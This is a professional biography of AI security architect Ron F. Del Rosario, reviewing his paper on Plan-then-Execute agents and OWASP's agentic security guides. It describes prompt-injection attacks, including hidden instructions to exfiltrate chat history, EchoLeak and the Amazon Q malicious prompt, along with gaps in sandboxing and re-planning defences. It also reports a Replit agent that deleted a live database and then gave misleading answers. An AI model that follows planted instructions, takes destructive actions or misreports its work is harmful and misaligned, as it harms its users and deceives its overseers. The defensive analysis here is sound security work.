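# Ron F. Del Rosario: A Professional Biography

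## Education, early security jobs and the move into machine learning, 1996–2023

Ron F. Del Rosario is a security architect who has led AI security for business units of SAP, the German maker of business software. He also co-leads the Agentic Security Initiative, a volunteer group that writes guidance on securing AI agents. He says he earned a degree in journalism, entered security through internet telephony, and moved into machine learning in 2018.

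Most of that career falls under product security, the work of making the software a company sells safe to use, from design and code to testing and response to flaws. *New NIST White Paper on Secure Software Development* (Schneider, 2019), an article on SAP's blog, traces SAP's version of this work to Bill Gates's February 2002 memo to Microsoft employees and the development process Microsoft built afterwards. SAP followed with its own secure development process and a common set of security requirements for all its application teams. Product security routinely includes threat modelling, which means listing the ways someone could attack a system, and a defence against each attack, before a company builds or releases it. For a login page, the list might include a program that guesses thousands of passwords, with a limit on attempts as the defence.

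Del Rosario's later career concerns large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or instructions in reply to a prompt. An AI agent uses an LLM to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as search, email or databases. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect when they arrive in a web page, file or email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose tool returns text ordering it to send the user's whole chat history to an outside site. An agent that chooses each step based on what it has just read may well follow that order.

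The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose volunteers publish free security guidance. Its generative AI project had flagship status by 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors*, 2025), and in 2026 the project reported more than 25,000 members (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

### What the biography rests on

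Nearly all public information about Del Rosario's career before 2021 appears to come from him. The recruiting site Stackforce has the fullest account, in what looks like a copy of his own career profile, with dates and duties for each post. One entry is in the first person ("I was Five9's first hire Security Engineer"), which suggests he wrote it, and the lengths of time listed for his current jobs date the copy to about April 2026. Stackforce has added the label "CEO" under his name, but the profile lists no chief executive post, so the label seems unreliable.

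OWASP's official biography, on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Core Team Member* page, is much shorter. It lists him as Head of AI Security for SAP Intelligent Spend and Business Network (SAP ISBN), the unit for purchasing, spending and supplier software, and has one sentence on his work since 2018. It doesn't give his employment dates, schooling or earlier employers. It also shares whole phrases with the Stackforce profile, including "pioneer in AI/ML security" and the "internal frameworks" he is said to have developed, so he presumably supplied both. The page is good evidence that OWASP recognises him as a core team member, but not for anything he did before that.

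The third biography, a paragraph on the organisation-chart site The Org, lists the same job titles without dates and wrongly places Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, "prior to SAP". According to the profile's dates, he worked at SAP from October 2017 to July 2021, at Palo Alto Networks until March 2023, and then at SAP again. The Org's order makes his SAP posts look like a single stretch after Palo Alto Networks, which obscures the years when he first took up machine learning.

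A US patent, whose application dates from July 2021, and the 2025 paper, which lists his SAP affiliation, are better supported than a biography. Neither provides evidence about his jobs before SAP, and no known conference biography confirms the profile's dates.

### One degree and a good deal of training

The profile lists one degree, from the University of the Philippines. The other education entries are vocational training, a certificate and short courses, several of them from institutions whose names could mislead a hasty reader.

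| Years | Provider | Subject | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | University of the Philippines | Mass communications (journalism) | Bachelor's degree |
| 2005–2006 | Cisco Networking Academy | Networking and telecommunications | Vocational training |
| 2014–2016 | Stanford University | Advanced computer security | Certificate |
| 2018 | NVIDIA Deep Learning Institute | Deep learning for computer vision | Short course |
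| 2019 | DeepLearning.AI | Neural networks and deep learning | Series of short courses |
| 2020 | Stanford Continuing Studies | Human-centred AI | Short course |
| 2025 | University of California, Berkeley | Advanced LLM agents | Short course, January to April |

Deep learning, the subject of the 2018 and 2019 courses, is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The Berkeley entry is the easiest to overstate. The Org describes Del Rosario as "pursuing advanced studies" there, which sounds like a graduate programme, but the profile lists a course that lasted about four months. Neither of the two Stanford entries is a degree.

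He seems to have studied mostly for the job he already had. He took the Cisco training in his first years in telephony, earned the security certificate while working as a security officer, and took the deep learning courses in his first years at SAP.

### Telephony, penetration testing and Five9

According to the profile, Del Rosario worked for four years after university as a self-employed IT consultant in the Philippines, laying network cable and administering Windows systems for local businesses. In April 2005 he joined Synergia Cybercare, an outsourcing company that ran call centres on software from Five9. Five9 (2021) describes itself as a provider of cloud call-centre software, which customers use over the internet.

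At Synergia, Del Rosario worked on voice over IP, which carries telephone calls as internet data. He set up gateways that let the company avoid international telephone rates, and configured customers' firewalls to admit two protocols, one for starting a call and one for carrying the sound. Deciding what a firewall lets through is a security decision, although his job title didn't mention security. A year later he moved to Five9 itself, still in the Philippines. Until May 2007, he assessed customers' networks before installation and traced faults by recording and reading their traffic.

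Del Rosario's profile lists his first job with security in its title as freelance work from 2007 to 2011, when he ran annual penetration tests for manufacturers and materials research companies. A penetration tester attacks a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. His tests also included social engineering, which means tricking staff. The tools he lists cover the usual sequence: Nmap to find machines and the services they expose, Nessus to check those services for known flaws, and Metasploit to show that a flaw lets an attacker in. He also lists ZAP, a free web application scanner that came out of OWASP, where he later volunteered.

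He returned to Five9 in October 2011, this time in California, and stayed six years. According to the profile, he was the company's first security engineer and later its information security officer. The profile lists one title for all six years, so the date of his promotion is unknown. He reported to the chief information security officer, a separate post, and later to the vice president of cloud operations. Five9 hired Hardik Parekh, formerly of Splunk, as chief information security officer in June 2021.

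Much of the job was vulnerability management and compliance. Vulnerability management means scanning a company's systems for known flaws, ranking them and making sure engineers fix them. Compliance means showing auditors and regulators that the company follows particular rules, and many apply to a call-centre provider. The payment card industry's standard applies because customers read out card numbers over the phone, and US health privacy law applies because some callers discuss their health. Federal telecommunications rules cover call records and lawful wiretaps. Del Rosario lists both duties and all these rules, along with product security and some participation in research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

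### SAP, 2017–2021

In October 2017 Del Rosario joined SAP as a senior security engineer for Sales Cloud, part of the company's sales and customer service software. According to the profile, he reviewed Java code against a published secure-coding standard, wrote security requirements, and worked privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, into the design. SAP already had the common requirements that Schneider describes, so much of this work was presumably applying a company standard to one product.

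He moved into machine learning in December 2018, when he joined an internal SAP fellowship as a security research fellow. The fellowship lasted three months, overlapped with his engineering job and focused mainly on data loss prevention. This software monitors information leaving an organisation, by email or upload for instance, and blocks or flags what should stay inside. The simplest versions look for fixed patterns, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card, and miss material with no fixed shape, such as draft contracts or source code. A model trained on examples of sensitive and harmless documents may do better with such material, but it may also block ordinary email, a long-standing complaint about these systems.

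It is hard to judge how much Del Rosario did on this. The profile's wording is modest: he was to "contribute to research and documentation" of a machine learning system, and to use similar techniques in research on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines don't reach. The public record doesn't show whether SAP ever used the system. The subject came up again in a 2025 paper by Del Rosario and colleagues, which lists data loss prevention among the extra controls needed against an attacker who tricks an AI agent into sending out internal data.

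In March 2019 he was promoted to principal security architect for Sales Cloud and SAP's sales performance software. His work covered design, penetration tests, incident response and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. He became lead application security architect in May 2020, managing engineers, and was director of application security for six months from January 2021. As director he was responsible for security standards, threat modelling, developer training and "Innovation", under which the profile mentions patents.

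### The patent

US patent 12,032,703 is the only publicly available technical work from these years. Justia's *Patents Assigned to SAP* lists Ronald Del Rosario as the sole inventor and SAP SE as the owner, with a filing date of 6 July 2021 and a grant date of 9 July 2024. Patent Leaderboard gives the title as "Automatically rating the product's security during software development" and lists no other patent under that name.

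The man named on the patent is almost certainly Del Rosario. His employer owns the patent, its subject matches his job, and it was filed in the month his profile gives for his departure from SAP. The profile also lists a patent on using AI and machine learning for secure software development. The match is still an inference, because the patent gives the first name as "Ronald" and has no middle initial.

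The abstract on Justia sets out a method for making sense of what security scanners produce:

1. The system receives a report from at least one vulnerability evaluation tool, a program that examines an application for flaws.
2. It breaks the report's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns a portion of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that text.
3. It passes the vector to a machine learning model.
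4. The model classifies the vector by reference to a stored set of other vectors. These come from a database of vulnerability policies, the flaws that an evaluation of the application has to cover.
5. When the model finds a match, the system reports that the application contains the corresponding vulnerability.

The model was probably used to connect related findings from different scanners. One scanner might report "SQL injection in login form" and another "unsanitised input reaches database query". These can be the same flaw, but a plain text search would miss the connection, so a person would have to look for such matches across hundreds of findings every time the code changes. If the model places both texts near the same policy entry, the system can match them automatically.

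The title mentions a rating, but the abstract ends at the matching step. It gives no formula for turning matches into a score and doesn't indicate whether a serious flaw counts for more than a trivial one. It also has no test results, so readers can't tell how often the model matches correctly. A missed match would make an insecure product look safe. The patent is a legal claim to a method, so it doesn't show that SAP built the tool.

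In April 2020, fifteen months before the filing, Microsoft's *Secure the software development lifecycle with machine learning* presented a model that identified and classified security bugs from the names of bug reports alone. Microsoft had an obvious motive, since its 47,000 developers generated nearly 30,000 bugs a month. Both methods use a model to process security findings as text, but Del Rosario's starts from scanner reports and produces a list of required checks.

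### Palo Alto Networks, 2021–2023

Del Rosario joined Palo Alto Networks in July 2021 as a senior security architect and leader of the US team in its product security architecture group. Flaws in a security company's products carry higher stakes than flaws in most software, because a flaw in a firewall can expose the network it protects. His team set security requirements, reviewed designs and did threat modelling for the company's firewalls, cloud security services and threat intelligence products. He also co-led the internal service that carried out the threat modelling.

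According to the profile, he also led a research initiative on trusted machine learning, covering the secure design, development, deployment and governance of models. At SAP he had used machine learning as a tool for security work, but this initiative was about protecting the models themselves, for example from someone who tampers with their training data or crafts inputs to fool them. The profile has one line on the initiative and mentions no paper, tool or standard that came out of it. In April 2023 he returned to SAP, this time to SAP ISBN.

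### "Pioneer in AI/ML security since 2018"

This claim appears in both Del Rosario's profile and the OWASP GenAI Security Project biography. A starting date of 2018 is defensible because the NVIDIA course is from that year and the fellowship began that December.

"Pioneer" is much harder to support, because SAP itself had done earlier work in this area. *Threat modeling tool using machine learning* (Fach and El Khoury, 2019) is an SAP patent whose application dates from July 2017, about three months before Del Rosario joined the company. It describes a system that takes data about a piece of software and uses a trained model to produce a threat model with countermeasures. In 2018 the journal of ISACA, a professional association, also published *Applying AI in Application Security*, an article on training decision trees, which sort cases by a series of learned tests, to recognise attacks on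 web applications.

All of this work, like the fellowship and the patent, applies machine learning to security. If "AI/ML security" means protecting AI systems themselves, the subject of Del Rosario's later work, then the first dated trace of it in his record is the Palo Alto Networks initiative, which began in July 2021 at the earliest. Both biographies also credit him with internal frameworks for governing the security of AI and for checking that a company's AI systems are safely set up. These frameworks could be early and good, but they are internal, and neither biography dates them more closely than "since 2018".

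## AI security posts at SAP and a paper on safer agent design, 2023–2026

Del Rosario joined SAP ISBN in April 2023 as chief security architect and AI security lead. Two vice-president posts followed. In September 2025, he and two co-authors published a paper on building AI agents that withstand prompt injection. Outsiders can judge the paper, unlike his work inside SAP.

### Three posts in two business units

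A security certificate lists ISBN's products as SAP Ariba, SAP Business Network, SAP Concur, TripIt and SAP Fieldglass (SAP, 2025). Broadly, Ariba handles purchasing, Business Network connects buyers with suppliers, Concur and TripIt cover business travel and expenses, and Fieldglass manages contractors. Much of this work involves documents from other companies. An AI agent that reads a supplier's invoice is reading an outsider's text, so indirect prompt injection is an obvious worry for ISBN.

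The dates and duties of Del Rosario's posts come from Stackforce's copy of his profile. In the first post, he set the security architecture for ISBN's cloud products and the strategy for securing their AI. He also did research, trained architects and developers, and worked with the ethics, legal, privacy and compliance teams on AI governance, which generally means deciding which uses of AI a company allows, on what conditions and with whose approval.

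He became vice president and head of AI security for ISBN in April 2025, reporting to the chief product security officer. His duties look much the same as before, but with AI security engineering and work with outside bodies such as OWASP and NIST, the US standards agency, added. According to the profile, he took the same title in Supply Chain Management in January 2026. He reports there to a business information security officer, an executive who typically handles security for one part of a company. The duties listed for this post match those for ISBN, except for one missing line.

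The Stackforce copy is the only source for this last move. The undated biography from the OWASP GenAI Security Project lists the ISBN post instead. The programme for a March 2026 summit, published by OWASP (2026), lists him as "VP, Head of AI Security, SAP" without naming a unit, so it neither confirms nor rules out the move. SAP did not simply rename ISBN, because SAP (2026) was still using the name on a certificate in June.

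The most likely explanation is that the OWASP biography is out of date, although other entries on the same page have been updated. The March programme lists Helen Oakley, an SAP colleague, as a senior director, and the OWASP page now lists her as a vice president. Both of Del Rosario's unit names may be out of date, because SAPinsider (2026) reports that SAP merged its spend management and supply chain teams into one organisation from 1 July 2026.

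Whichever unit is correct, these posts are in a business unit, although the title in the OWASP programme could be read as covering all of SAP. SAP Global Security and Compliance handles security for the whole company. Sebastian Lange, the chief security officer, leads it with Marielle Ehrmann, according to SC Media's *Sebastian Lange*. It has its own "Secure AI CoE" (presumably a centre of excellence), according to SAP's staff biography *Francesco Di Cerbo*.

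Oakley is vice president of software and AI security, according to CyberRisk Alliance's *Helen Oakley*. In an earlier post in the company-wide organisation, she set security requirements for every stage of development, according to SecureWorld's *About the Speaker*. Another SAP architect leads on the security of machine learning operations, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Manish Kumar Yadav*. SAP's AI Ethics Office coordinates a global policy described in the company's *Responsible AI*. Del Rosario's governance work therefore probably involved applying company rules in one unit more than writing them.

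### AI security posture management

According to his biographies, Del Rosario's internal frameworks cover "AI Security Posture Management", an industry term for keeping track of a company's AI systems and checking that their set-up is safe. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a commercial version with three functions:

- It finds the company's generative AI applications and lists their components and data.
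- It recommends security fixes.
- It traces attack paths, the chains of weaknesses that an attacker could follow to something valuable. One might run from a public website, through a server account with too many permissions, to a store of customer records.

Elsewhere Microsoft calls discovery arguably the principal role, which makes sense, since a security team can't defend a chatbot it doesn't know about.

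Del Rosario's version may work differently. Neither biography points to a published copy, so it isn't clear whether the frameworks are software, checklists or policies.

### Planner, executor and verifier

In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a design called Plan-then-Execute. The co-authors are Klaudia Krawiecka, who gives the Association for Computing Machinery as her affiliation, and Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford's engineering science department. The paper doesn't record who wrote what. It is a guide to an existing design. It cites a February 2024 article on such agents by LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building them, and takes much of its security argument from a June 2025 article by Adnan Masood. Its own contribution is to collect the arguments, add further defences and supply sample code for the LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen toolkits.

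The design splits an agent into a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a strong LLM, reads the user's request and writes the whole plan, for example as a list of steps, each with a task and the tool it needs. The executor then carries out the steps one at a time. It can be a smaller LLM or ordinary code that matches each step to a function. In the LangGraph sample, GPT-4o plans and the cheaper GPT-4o mini executes. An optional verifier checks the plan before anything runs. This can be a person, a second LLM with a different prompt, or a program that applies fixed rules.

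The authors contrast this with ReAct, short for "reason and act", a common design with no advance plan. A ReAct agent writes a thought about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result, and uses it to write its next thought. This suits short or unpredictable jobs because the agent can change course at once, but it also gives anyone who controls a result a chance to influence the next step.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest company report, emailed to the chief executive. In the paper's example the plan has two steps:

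1. Search the web for the report.
2. Summarise the report and email it to the chief executive.

An attacker who controls the website hides an instruction in the report to send the user's chat history to an outside address. A ReAct agent reads that instruction while it is still deciding what to do, and may add a step to follow it. A Plan-then-Execute agent finishes its list of steps before it opens the website, and its executor takes only the steps on that list, which don't include sending the chat history. Del Rosario and his co-authors call this control-flow integrity, a term from traditional software security for keeping a program to the sequence of operations its developers intended.

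The attacker can still reach the chief executive. If the report contains a link to a fake login page, the agent may copy the link into its summary and send it while still following the plan. The email then comes from the company's own system, which probably makes it more convincing than most phishing. As Del Rosario and colleagues point out, the plan protects the order of the steps but not the data that passes between them.

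The weakness goes further than they acknowledge. They write that injected text might end up in the body of an email but can't cause a new, unplanned action. This holds if ordinary code fills in the address. But in their LangGraph sample, the executor for each step is a small ReAct agent with one tool, and its prompt includes the results of all earlier steps. The plan fixes the agent's tool but not the tool's inputs. Built this way, the agent in the email example could send the summary to the wrong person, or send a second email, within its planned step. The sample's task ends by saving answers to a file, with a tool that accepts any filename and overwrites existing files. The planner could fix the address or filename in advance, with ordinary code to enforce it, but the sample doesn't do this.

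An agent also can't fully plan some jobs in advance. If a user asks it to read an email and follow the instructions in it, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email. The design doesn't protect against a malicious user either, because the planner has to read the user's request.

### The defences around the plan

The paper argues that developers shouldn't rely on an LLM to police itself, because telling a model never to follow malicious instructions is too brittle to count as security. It recommends several layers of defense and says the software around the model should limit the damage a hijacked model can do.

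The executor gets only the tool that the current step needs. While adding up a bill, it has a calculator but no email tool, so injected text can't make it send an email. CrewAI supports this directly, because a list of tools attached to a task overrides the agent's own list. The default is less safe, because the agent keeps all its tools if the developer leaves the task's list undefined.

Role-based permissions limit what an agent may ever do, whatever the step. An agent with the role "DataReader" could read files but never write or send anything, and the system would refuse a forbidden tool even if the plan called for it. The paper presents this as a proposal, since CrewAI and similar toolkits hadn't built it in. Having the planner assign the roles undermines the protection, because an attacker who can influence the planner may also be able to get a more powerful role. A developer would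 do better to set the roles separately.

**Isolated code execution.** Some agents write and run their own programs. The authors insist that this code run in a container, a sealed-off environment that the system creates for one job and then destroys, so that a malicious program can't delete files on the host machine. For low-risk steps such as reading a report, they would allow lighter restrictions to save time and money.

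The samples fall short of this in two places. The LangGraph calculator runs a model-written expression as Python code on the host machine. Its only safeguard is the removal of Python's built-in functions, a restriction programmers have long known how to get around. The AutoGen sample uses Docker, the standard container software. The authors write that code in the container can't reach the network unless someone configures it to, but Docker normally gives new containers internet access, and the sample doesn't turn this off. Malicious code would struggle to damage the host but could still send out any data it had.

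One design uses a separate model for untrusted data. This model, called the quarantined LLM, reads the web page and passes only a summary or a few extracted facts to the privileged LLM, which does the planning and never sees the raw page. How well this works depends on what the quarantined LLM is allowed to return. If it can return only a date or a sum of money, an attacker can make it return a false value but can't pass an instruction through it. A free-text summary gives much weaker protection because it may still contain the hidden instruction.

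The paper also recommends filtering incoming data and outgoing messages, for example by removing scripts, looking for known injection phrases and catching personal information. Format checks can be strict, but a list of known phrases is easy to evade by rewording, which makes it closer to the brittle defences the paper rejects elsewhere.

Human approval requires the agent to stop before a payment, a change to a live database or an important email, and wait for a person to agree.

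### Re-planning

The largest gap in the paper's argument comes from its advice on reliability. The paper reasonably calls a static plan brittle, because tools fail, websites return odd results, and an early discovery can make later steps pointless. It therefore recommends a re-planner, an LLM that reviews progress after each step. The re-planner receives the original goal, the original plan, and the history of completed steps with their outcomes. It can then continue, stop, or write a new plan.

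The history may include the attacker's web page. In the email example, the re-planner would read the instruction to send out the chat history while it can add steps, which is the weakness of ReAct that the design was meant to remove. The attack may be harder than against ReAct because the re-planner also sees the original goal and plan, but the architecture no longer prevents it. Del Rosario and colleagues list re-planning among their core recommendations and don't discuss this risk. In their comparison table, they still credit the design with locking the sequence of steps before any tool runs.

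Their paper contains a partial answer, though they offer it for speed and resilience. The planner can write alternatives into the original plan, such as "if the first search tool fails, try the second", but only for problems that someone foresaw. An attacker may be able to trigger an alternative by making the first tool fail, but can't add a new one.

For the rest, a re-planner could work from a bare record of which steps succeeded, or from strictly limited facts supplied by the quarantined model. Each new plan could also be checked against fixed rules. The authors cite ACE, a system by Evan Li and colleagues that checks a plan against set policies on where information may flow before it runs anything. A rule against putting customer records in outside emails, for example, would apply to a second plan as well as the first.

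### When a person should check

In their section on permissions, the authors argue that for critical systems, a person's most important chance to step in comes after the agent has written its plan and before it acts. They call this Plan-Validate-Execute and recommend it for medicine, finance and industrial control. But they later report a 2025 study by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, in which involving users in planning did not consistently improve the plans. Some users trusted a confident but wrong plan, and some added new errors while trying to fix it. People did better at checking individual actions during execution.

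The paper proposes letting the agent plan alone in many critical systems while a person supervises the steps, and adding expert approval of the plan where the stakes are highest. An expert who approves a plan does a different job from a user who helps write one, so the two findings are compatible. But the paper also states that even experts can fall for a convincing bad plan, and it cites no evidence that expert approval works better.

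The two checks also catch different problems. In the email example, a reviewer would probably approve the plan, because searching for a report and emailing a summary is harmless. The strange link appears only in the finished email, where a careful person might notice it. For prompt injection, checking the email is therefore more useful than checking the plan, but it is also more work, and a person who has to approve fifty emails a day may stop reading them.

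### Borrowed figures and no experiment

Two figures in the paper come from other sources, not from its own tests. The estimate that a single planning call can use 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, is from a 2025 article by Dave Patten. That can be more than a ReAct agent needs for an entire simple task. The speed-up of up to 3.6 times is from research on a system called LLMCompiler, cited through an article by LangChain. LLMCompiler runs independent steps at the same time, such as two unrelated web searches. The speed-up is therefore evidence for running steps in parallel, whereas a basic Plan-then-Execute agent runs them one after another.

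The paper reports no experiment of its own. Its appendices contain the three code samples and three comparison tables, which rate the designs in words such as "high" and "low". The claim that a fixed plan blocks added steps follows from the way the agent works, but the practical claims need testing. A fair test would give both kinds of agent the same tasks with the same planted instructions, then count the harmful actions and the tasks completed, with re-planning switched on and off. Without those numbers, a company can't tell from the paper how much protection the full set of defences would add, or how much useful work it would lose.

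## Co-leading OWASP's work on AI agents, 2024–2026

Del Rosario's best-documented public role is co-lead of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI). In 2025 the initiative published several guides and a list of ten security risks for agents. OWASP's pages confirm the role, but the work is collective, and it is often unclear which parts are his.

### From a list of LLM risks to a group for agents

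The GenAI Security Project began in 2023 as a single list, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. In early 2024 the volunteers also began writing for managers, with a governance checklist and a guide to handling deepfakes. In March 2025 OWASP renamed the effort and made the original list one initiative among several (OWASP, 2025). It also promoted the project to flagship status, which requires a vote by OWASP's global board. By then the project had more than 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 active members.

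One entry on the LLM list was "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model more power to act than its job needs. Agents soon raised more problems than one entry could cover. When OWASP (2024) launched the ASI that December, it pointed to four features of agents:

- They plan. An agent can split a goal into smaller tasks and change its approach, which may take it around a safeguard.
- They remember, so false information planted in one session can affect later ones.
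- They use tools, and may call outside services or run code without asking anyone.
- They can work in groups, too fast and in too many places for a person to check each decision.

### Who leads what

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post that John Sotiropoulos, Keren Katz and Del Rosario published with the list in December 2025, gives the clearest statement of their roles. It describes Sotiropoulos as a board member of the project, co-lead of the ASI and chair of the agentic Top 10, Katz as co-lead of the Top 10, and Del Rosario as a member of the project's core team and co-lead of the ASI. Del Rosario therefore helped to run the group that produced the list, but he did not lead the list itself.

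According to his biography in AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue* (2026), Del Rosario also co-founded the initiative. He presumably supplied that text, though it fits the official credits. The same page also lists Evgeniy Kokuykin, chief executive of HiveTrace, as a co-lead of the ASI, so more than two people may now hold the title.

### The guides

The first guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, came out in February 2025. Version 1.1 followed in December and credits Del Rosario most clearly. The contributor list in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) names him and Sotiropoulos as co-leads, followed by 37 other people, three of whom also worked at SAP. The list doesn't show who wrote which part.

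The guide maps the usual parts of an agent, such as its model, memory and tools, and explains how an attacker could abuse each. One example is the "confused deputy", an agent with more permissions than its user. Suppose an employee can't open the salary database but the company's agent can. If the agent doesn't check who is asking, the employee can tell it to fetch the salaries. The remedy is to limit the agent to its user's permissions and check them for each request.

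Three longer examples apply the threats to whole systems. One involves an agent that processes employees' expense claims, a field in which SAP sells Concur. In one attack, an attacker submits an invoice that tricks the agent into emailing customer records to an outside address. In another, the attacker floods human reviewers with thousands of trivial approval requests until they approve a large fraudulent payment without proper review.

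For this second attack, OWASP recommends ranking requests by risk, approving the low-risk ones automatically and limiting how many reach a person. This is sensible, but an attacker who can get a fraudulent claim rated as low-risk will then have it approved without needing to tire out a reviewer.

The December update seems to have been hurried. The threat model section still says that supply chain attacks have no separate entry because the LLM list covers them, but later examples include supply chain compromise as threat T17.

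Three more guides came out in 2025:

- OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published in April, covers systems in which several agents work together. It applies MAESTRO, a threat modelling method that examines a system layer by layer. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, had introduced the method in February.
- The guide to securing agentic applications followed on 28 July, with technical advice for developers and security staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*.
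- *The State of Agentic Security and Governance* deals with regulation and responsible deployment.

As co-lead, Del Rosario shares responsibility for the programme behind these guides. That doesn't make him an author of any one of them.

### Ten risks

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared on 9 December 2025, and OWASP announced it the next day. OWASP (2025) credits input from more than 100 contributors, while the co-signed post refers to "hundreds of experts". The list is shorter and easier to use than the catalogue of threats it draws on.

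| Code | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the user's aim with an attacker's |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | An agent picks up passwords or permissions meant for someone else |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or prompt from outside is malicious |
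| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in an agent's memory affects later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker fakes or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through a chain of agents |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing agent persuades a person to approve something harmful |
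| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting |

### Goal hijack: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in 2025. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of the attack:

1. An attacker sends an employee an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments.
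2. The employee later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread.
3. Copilot reads the instruction and sends the emails and attachments to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click a link or open a suspicious file. Copilot works with the employee's own permissions, so a system that checks only whether the employee may read each file would let the whole attack through.

OWASP advises treating all natural-language input as untrusted, including documents and emails the agent looks up itself. Sotiropoulos also recommends tighter permissions for the agent, content checks, monitoring and separation of duties. Separation probably helps most here, because if the component that reads outside email can't send email, the hidden instruction can still spoil the summary but can't get the files sent. The fixed plan in Del Rosario's 2025 paper has a similar purpose.

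Sotiropoulos and his co-authors write in their post as though such prompts had already turned assistants into "silent exfiltration engines". EchoLeak came from security researchers, so it is good evidence that the attack works, but not that criminals used it.

### Tool misuse: Amazon Q

In an article for AI Cyber, Del Rosario and six co-authors describe a July 2025 case involving the Amazon Q coding assistant. Someone reportedly altered an open-source code repository, and the extension's normal update then delivered a malicious prompt to users. The prompt could have led the assistant to run harmful commands with tools that users had already allowed.

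Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* puts the assistant's installations at more than 950,000. Such an update could spread that far, but the figure does not show how many people it harmed, and Del Rosario and his co-authors report no damage.

The recommended defences include narrow limits on each tool, isolated environments for running commands, and approval before individual actions. Sotiropoulos also recommends signed components and fixed version numbers. A signature would have helped little here, because it only proves that an update came from its publisher, as this one did. A fixed version would have protected users who hadn't yet updated. For everyone else, the best protection was an assistant that couldn't delete anything important without the user's approval.

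The post classifies the Amazon Q incident as tool misuse, but the magazine article, which the post's three authors also signed, presents it as a supply chain attack. Both labels fit, since the prompt arrived through the supply chain and would have done its damage through the tools. The overlap does little harm in a checklist but matters more to anyone counting incidents by category, because the totals depend on which label they pick.

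### Rogue agents: Replit

Replit makes a coding tool with an agent that writes and runs software. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself and ran a command that deleted a live database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The case matters because nobody attacked the system in this account, so defences against outsiders would not have prevented the deletion.

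Del Rosario and his co-authors describe rogue agents in terms of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which suggests something close to a plan. Sotiropoulos is calmer in his slides from January 2026, where he says deceptive behaviour is not "a Terminator Movie" and cites OpenAI research that attributes hallucinations partly to an emphasis on supplying answers. On that view, the agent's false report may have been a hallucination rather than a deliberate deception.

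For rogue agents, SC Media highlights the governance gap that arises when each action looks legitimate on its own. It reports that the list's defences include "kill switches", which cut off a compromised tool or connection. Sotiropoulos also recommends logging, limiting how much an agent can do at once, and treating odd behaviour as a company would treat an insider threat. Most of these measures work only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database. It would be better to keep the agent away from live data, or to require a person's approval before it deletes anything.

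The category is also rather loose. Sumeet Jeswani, a Google consultant who contributed to the list, illustrated it in an *AI Cyber* interview with an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The airline had to answer for the mistake in court, but the chatbot hadn't gone rogue in the way Replit's agent did.

### The views Del Rosario has signed

The December post, which Del Rosario wrote with two other people, is the closest to a public statement of his views. Its main claim is that "Once AI began taking actions, the nature of security changed forever." A chatbot that obeys a planted instruction produces a bad answer, while an agent that obeys one may send money or delete files.

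This is right about the stakes but overstates how new the methods are. Narrow permissions, logging, isolated environments and signed software all long predate AI agents. The magazine article's other two incidents also involved ordinary software flaws. One flaw, in the agent-building toolkit Langflow, let outsiders run code without logging in, and attackers used it to spread a botnet. The other allowed the same kind of attack on a tool with about 600,000 downloads that connects agents to the design program Figma. Agents made both flaws more dangerous because the affected software can control what an agent does.

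Goal hijack is the better example of a real change. The attacker uses ordinary language, which the agent has to read to do its job, so developers can't remove the weakness with a normal software patch.

The magazine article has more practical advice than the post. It advises companies to match their defences to the agents they actually use, so a company with one assistant can leave most multi-agent risks for later. The first step is to list which agents exist, what code they load, which outside sources they trust and what permissions they inherit. This is close to the AI security posture management in Del Rosario's biographies, but seven people signed the article and nothing shows that he wrote that passage.

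There appears to be no public interview, article or recorded talk in which Del Rosario speaks alone. Stackforce calls him a "key speaker at top international security conferences", but this is hard to check without the conferences' names and dates. The programme for OWASP's March 2026 summit lists him, which is better evidence of a public role but doesn't show what his views are. OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 quotes Sotiropoulos, Katz and several other members of the ASI's core team, but not him.

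### Adoption and sponsors

In the same post, Del Rosario and his co-authors make four claims about the initiative's influence:

- Microsoft refers to *Threats and Mitigations* in its work on how agents fail.
- NVIDIA draws heavily on the threat modelling guide in a safety and security framework.
- GoDaddy has put the initiative's proposed naming service for agents into production.
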